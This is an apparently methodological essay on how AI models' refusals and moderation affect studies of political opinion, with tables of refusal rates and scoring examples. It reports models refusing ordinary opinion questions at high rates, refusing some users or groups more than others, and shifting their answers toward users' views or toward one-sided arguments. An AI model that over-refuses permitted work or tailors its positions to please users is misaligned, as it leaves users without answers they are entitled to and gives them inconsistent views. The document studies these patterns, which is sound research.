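Moderators on Polis often reject statements. *It Takes Three to Converse* groups 112 of its 119 consultations by whether participants could get through most of the available statements. Participants in these 112 consultations submitted 37,366 statements, and moderators rejected 16,926 of them, or 45%. The typical rate was lower, because a few large consultations account for many of the rejections. The median consultation rejected 14% of submissions in the group where participants could get through most of the statements, and 30% in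 the group where the list was too long.

If moderators mainly removed contested claims, rejected statements should have drawn more disagreement than others. The study took 1,212 rejected statements with at least ten votes from people other than the author and compared them with statements from the same consultations that had similar numbers of votes.

| Response | Rejected statements compared with others (percentage points) | 95% interval |
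|---|---|---|
| Agree | −9.3 | −14.1 to −4.4 |
| Disagree | +2.6 | −1.0 to +6.4 |
| Pass | +6.7 | +3.8 to +9.8 |

Participants agreed less often with the rejected statements, but mostly they passed instead of disagreeing. Perhaps many of the statements were unclear or off topic, so participants had nothing to agree or disagree with. The increase in disagreement was not statistically significant, although the interval includes a rise of up to about six points.

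The study gives no sign that moderators were mainly removing contested claims, but it is much weaker evidence about offensive ones. Moderators can reject a statement for any reason, including repetition. The comparison also covers only statements that stayed up long enough to get ten votes, and moderators probably removed the worst abuse before that. Researchers who use Polis data can restore the rejected statements and check whether the models' results change. Those who use Debate.org or Kialo can't, so they should say that their data was moderated.

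### How often models refuse

A sensitive statement shows which side a model takes only if the model answers it. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) reports on 7,500 scripted conversations with six current systems. In the conversations about abortion, the user asked whether it should be legal and then pressed twice for a direct answer. GPT-5.5 refused 7% of the time, and the other five systems 76% to 100%. When the user had revealed nothing about their own views, as in most tests with debate statements, GPT-5.5 refused 2% of the time and the others at least 98%.

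These figures are high partly because Timoneda counts an answer as a refusal if it sets out both sides without endorsing one. Most studies would class many of these as moderated answers, which older models also gave increasingly often. Refusal rates also vary by subject. On climate change, five of the six systems almost never refused, and the sixth, Google's Gemma 4, refused 16% of the time.

Refusal rates are much lower in studies that give models other tasks and define refusal more narrowly. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) reports how often models decline to help when asked to present one side of a political issue. *Poli-Bias* (2026) tests models on prompts about conflicts between countries.

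| Study | What the model was asked for | What counts as a refusal | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timoneda | its view on abortion | giving no view, including both-sides answers | 7% (GPT-5.5) | 100% (Gemma 4) |
| *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* | help with one side of an issue | declining to help | 0% (a model the researchers retrained) | 10% (Grok 4.3) |
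| *Poli-Bias* | analysis of an international conflict | refusing the whole task | 0% (Mistral Small 3.2) | 22% (Qwen3.5-122B) |

Grok 4.3 refused 85% of the time when Timoneda's users asked for its view on abortion, and 10% of the time when they asked for help with one side of an issue. If a model refuses too many debate statements, a researcher could therefore ask it for a short speech on each claim instead. But the speech would show what the model is willing to write for a user, which may differ from the side it takes when asked for its view.

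A refusal can also have different causes. In *Behavioral Coherence* (2025), models answered a survey about abortion while playing women of various backgrounds. One small model, Llama 3.1 8B, refused for 8% to 10% of the personas in each run. The reasons it gave included the subject, answer options it called stigmatising, and the persona being a minor. To tell whether the wording or the subject causes a refusal, a researcher testing debate statements could give the model each offensive statement and a polite version of the same claim. The cause is probably the wording if the model refuses only the original, and the subject if it refuses both.

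#### Refusals that disappear

*MillStone* found that adding arguments to the prompt led Claude Opus 4 to answer questions it had often refused. When asked only to choose between two positions, the model refused 83.3% of the time on gun control, 74.4% on reparations for slavery and 37.8% on legalising abortion. It refused more than 30% of the time on 19 of the 107 issues, while the other models refused about 0.2% of the time on average. Opus 4's refusals almost disappeared when the prompt included arguments, even with equal numbers for each side. The researchers suspect that Anthropic trained the model not to give its own political views. If so, Opus 4 may have treated the prompts with arguments as requests to weigh evidence.

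Other studies have found similar effects. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Llama 4 Maverick refused in 29.8% of conversations when the user asked for its opinion, but no model refused in more than about 1% of conversations when the user argued a case. *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2026) found that one-sided arguments moved some neutral or refusing answers to the side the arguments supported, though in some formats the models stayed neutral regardless of the arguments.

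So the refusals are partly a product of the test format, which weakens the objection that models can't be tested on charged subjects. But the answer a model gives after reading arguments may not be the one it would have given without them. In *MillStone*, Llama 3.1 405B opposed the Affordable Care Act every time when it saw only arguments against the law, and 6.7% of the time when it also saw a single argument in favour. The choice of arguments could determine the result for a model this easily swayed.

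#### Refusals that remove statements for everyone

When a study drops any question that a model refuses, a few cautious models can filter an otherwise unfiltered set and so affect the results for the others. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compares models with respondents to a European survey and leaves out of its main analysis any question that at least one model refused completely. These included the two questions that people most often declined to answer. One asked respondents to place themselves on a left-right scale, and the other asked how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment at work.

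*MillStone* did something similar when it chose ten issues for testing four additional models. The researchers wanted issues on which the first five models strongly disagreed, but skipped those that Claude Opus 4 mostly refused. As a result, the four additional models weren't tested on gun control.

Offensive wording can lead to the same kind of loss. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) asked models to edit texts written by people, some of which contained hate speech. To avoid biasing its results, it excluded the cases where a model refused. That makes sense in a study of how models edit text, but in a study of their opinions, excluding refusals would discard offensive statements that the researcher had decided to keep.

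### Refusals as missing answers

Suppose a test has 1,000 statements, 800 ordinary and 200 sensitive. A model answers all the ordinary ones and agrees with 440. It answers only 80 of the sensitive ones and agrees with 20. The share of statements it agrees with depends on how the researcher treats the 120 refusals.

| Treatment | Calculation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Remove sensitive statements | 440 / 800 | 55% |
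| Keep them but drop refusals | 460 / 880 | 52.3% |
| Score each refusal as half an agreement | 520 / 1,000 | 52% |
| Assume the model would agree with 25% of the refused statements, as it did with those it answered | 490 / 1,000 | 49% |
| Assume it would disagree with every refused statement | 460 / 1,000 | 46% |
| Assume it would agree with every refused statement | 580 / 1,000 | 58% |

Dropping the refusals still removes some of the sensitive statements, which make up 20% of the test but only 9% of the answers. A second model that also agrees with 55% of ordinary statements and 25% of sensitive ones, but never refuses, would score 49%. The two models' scores would differ by more than three points, even though the models agreed equally often with the statements of each kind that they answered.

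The last two rows give the range of results the data allow, 46% to 58%. The width of this range always equals the share of statements the model refused, here 12 percentage points. Since the range includes 50%, the researcher can't tell whether the model would agree with most of the statements if it answered them all. Among the sensitive statements alone, the range is 10% to 70%. A standard 95% interval based only on the 80 answers is narrower, 17% to 35%, because it ignores the refusals.

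If the aim is to describe what users see, a refusal is a response rather than a missing answer. The model agrees with 46% of the statements, disagrees with 42% and refuses to answer 12%. These figures require no guess about how it would have answered the statements it refused, so a study should report them even if it also estimates the missing answers.

#### Why refusals are not random

Dropping refusals does more harm when models refuse some statements more than others, as they often do. In the study by Kashif and colleagues, three small models answered questions about Americans and North Koreans, such as how they would feel about working with someone from one of the two countries who had a particular mental health condition. Llama 3.1 8B refused 43 of 60 questions about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans, while the other two models refused none. Dropping the refusals would hide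 this difference. Keeping them but scoring only their wording made things worse, because a polite refusal contains nothing hateful. On one measure, the treatment of North Koreans then seemed less biased than before.

Refusals are also easy to miscount. In a second set of questions, Kashif and colleagues asked the models what to do in situations such as a request for housing assistance. They searched the answers for phrases such as "I can't", but the first version of the search missed 20 refusals about North Koreans because they used a curly apostrophe. For these questions, correcting the search raised the ratio of refusals about North Koreans to refusals about Americans from 1.15 to 1.76.

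Refusals can also vary with the user and the subject. Timoneda found that Claude Opus 4.8 gave a view on abortion in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and almost never to anyone else. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) describes an older Claude model that refused to predict opinion of Kamala Harris but not of Donald Trump. If a model mainly refuses statements from one political side, dropping the refusals skews the test towards the other side.

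#### Scoring a refusal as neutral

Some studies keep refusals in their data by treating them as neutral answers. *Think Again!* (Kour, Nakash and colleagues, 2025) gave models a "Refused" option in a survey on 20 subjects. One of its measures separates refusals from neutral answers by placing refusals on their own axis, equally far from agreement and disagreement. Another, which measures how strongly a model takes sides, scores both refusals and neutral answers as zero, so a model that refuses every question gets the same score as one that answers every question neutrally.

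Scoring refusals as neutral can hide a pattern or create one. Timoneda measured how far each system's position on a ten-point scale moved with each step in the user's views. On abortion, DeepSeek V4 Flash moved 1.53 points per step in the answers that took a side, but 0.36 when refusals counted as the midpoint. On climate change, the same change in scoring raised Gemma 4's figure from 0.20 to 0.69. Gemma refused sceptical users more often, so putting those refusals at the midpoint made it appear to move towards their views.

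A refusal can also look like opposition. *MillStone* lists gun control among the issues on which models disagreed most, because Claude 3.5 Haiku took the "pro" side in 98.9% of its answers and Claude Opus 4 in only 14.4%. But each model gave 90 answers per issue, and 75 of Opus 4's were refusals. Of its other 15 answers, 13 took the "pro" side and 2 were against. So when Opus 4 took a side, it usually took the same one as Haiku, though 15 answers are too few to conclude much more.

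When a model refuses most of the time, the worst-case range of possible results is too wide to be useful. Timoneda's range for how differently DeepSeek answers strongly liberal and strongly conservative users on abortion runs from −6.3 to 9.5 points. Narrowing this to 7.8 to 8.4 points requires assuming that changing the user's politics in one direction can only add answers. For Claude, the range includes zero even under that assumption.

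Researchers who compare an offensive statement with its polite version have an easier task, because they know which claims the model answered in both forms and can compare those answers directly. The result won't cover claims that the model refused in one or both forms, so they should report how many there were.

### Four policies

A policy for sensitive statements has to cover both the test and the published dataset. The table applies four policies to the example above.

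| Policy | Result | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep and publish everything | 46% agree, 42% disagree, 12% refused | covers every kind of statement | spreads abuse and personal data; a single total hides differences |
| Remove everything sensitive | 55% agree | easy to publish, with few refusals | no result for a fifth of the statements |
| Label and report separately | ordinary: 55% agree, 45% disagree; sensitive: 10% agree, 30% disagree, 60% refused | shows where the model behaves differently | labelling takes time, and annotators will sometimes disagree |
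| Test on everything, publish part | the same as for labelling, if the labels are kept | measures sensitive claims without republishing them all | outsiders can't fully check the result |

Keeping and publishing everything is hard to justify. Although the statements were already public, a dataset collects them in one place, and other people may copy it long after a site member has deleted the original post. Any policy should remove personal data, since it adds little to the test.

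Removing all sensitive statements makes sense when the model will never face them, or when the study is about something else, such as how prompt length affects answers. It is a poor choice for a general study of political opinions, because it would remove statements about assisted suicide and abortion along with the insults. The 55% would be accurate for ordinary statements, but researchers would need to state in the title and summary that the study covers only those.

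For most studies of expressed opinion, labelling is the best of the four options. Each statement should have separate labels for a charged subject and for offensive wording, because a model may refuse one and answer the other. At least two people should label each statement, preferably with different politics and backgrounds, since they will find different things offensive. Where they disagree, the researcher can calculate the results with and without the disputed label. Labelling 200 sensitive statements would take each annotator perhaps a day.

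Labelling also works well with partial publication. A team could publish the ordinary statements and the politely worded ones on charged subjects, and withhold those with offensive wording. If the statements come from an existing corpus, such as Durmus and Cardie's, the team can publish each withheld debate's identifier and labels without its text, so that other researchers with the corpus could rebuild the full set. Teams that collected their own statements could share the withheld ones on request.

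Publishing the models' answers can reveal withheld statements, because a model often repeats a statement before responding to it. For these statements, researchers could publish only whether each answer agreed, disagreed, took no side or refused. Withholding statements also keeps the dataset's copy of them out of future training data, though models may already have been trained on the originals.

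A team that decides to remove sensitive statements can first test the models on them. It could then report how many statements of each kind it removed, how often each model refused them, and how much the removal changed the overall result. In the example, readers would learn that the published 55% could have been anything from 46% to 58% on the full set.
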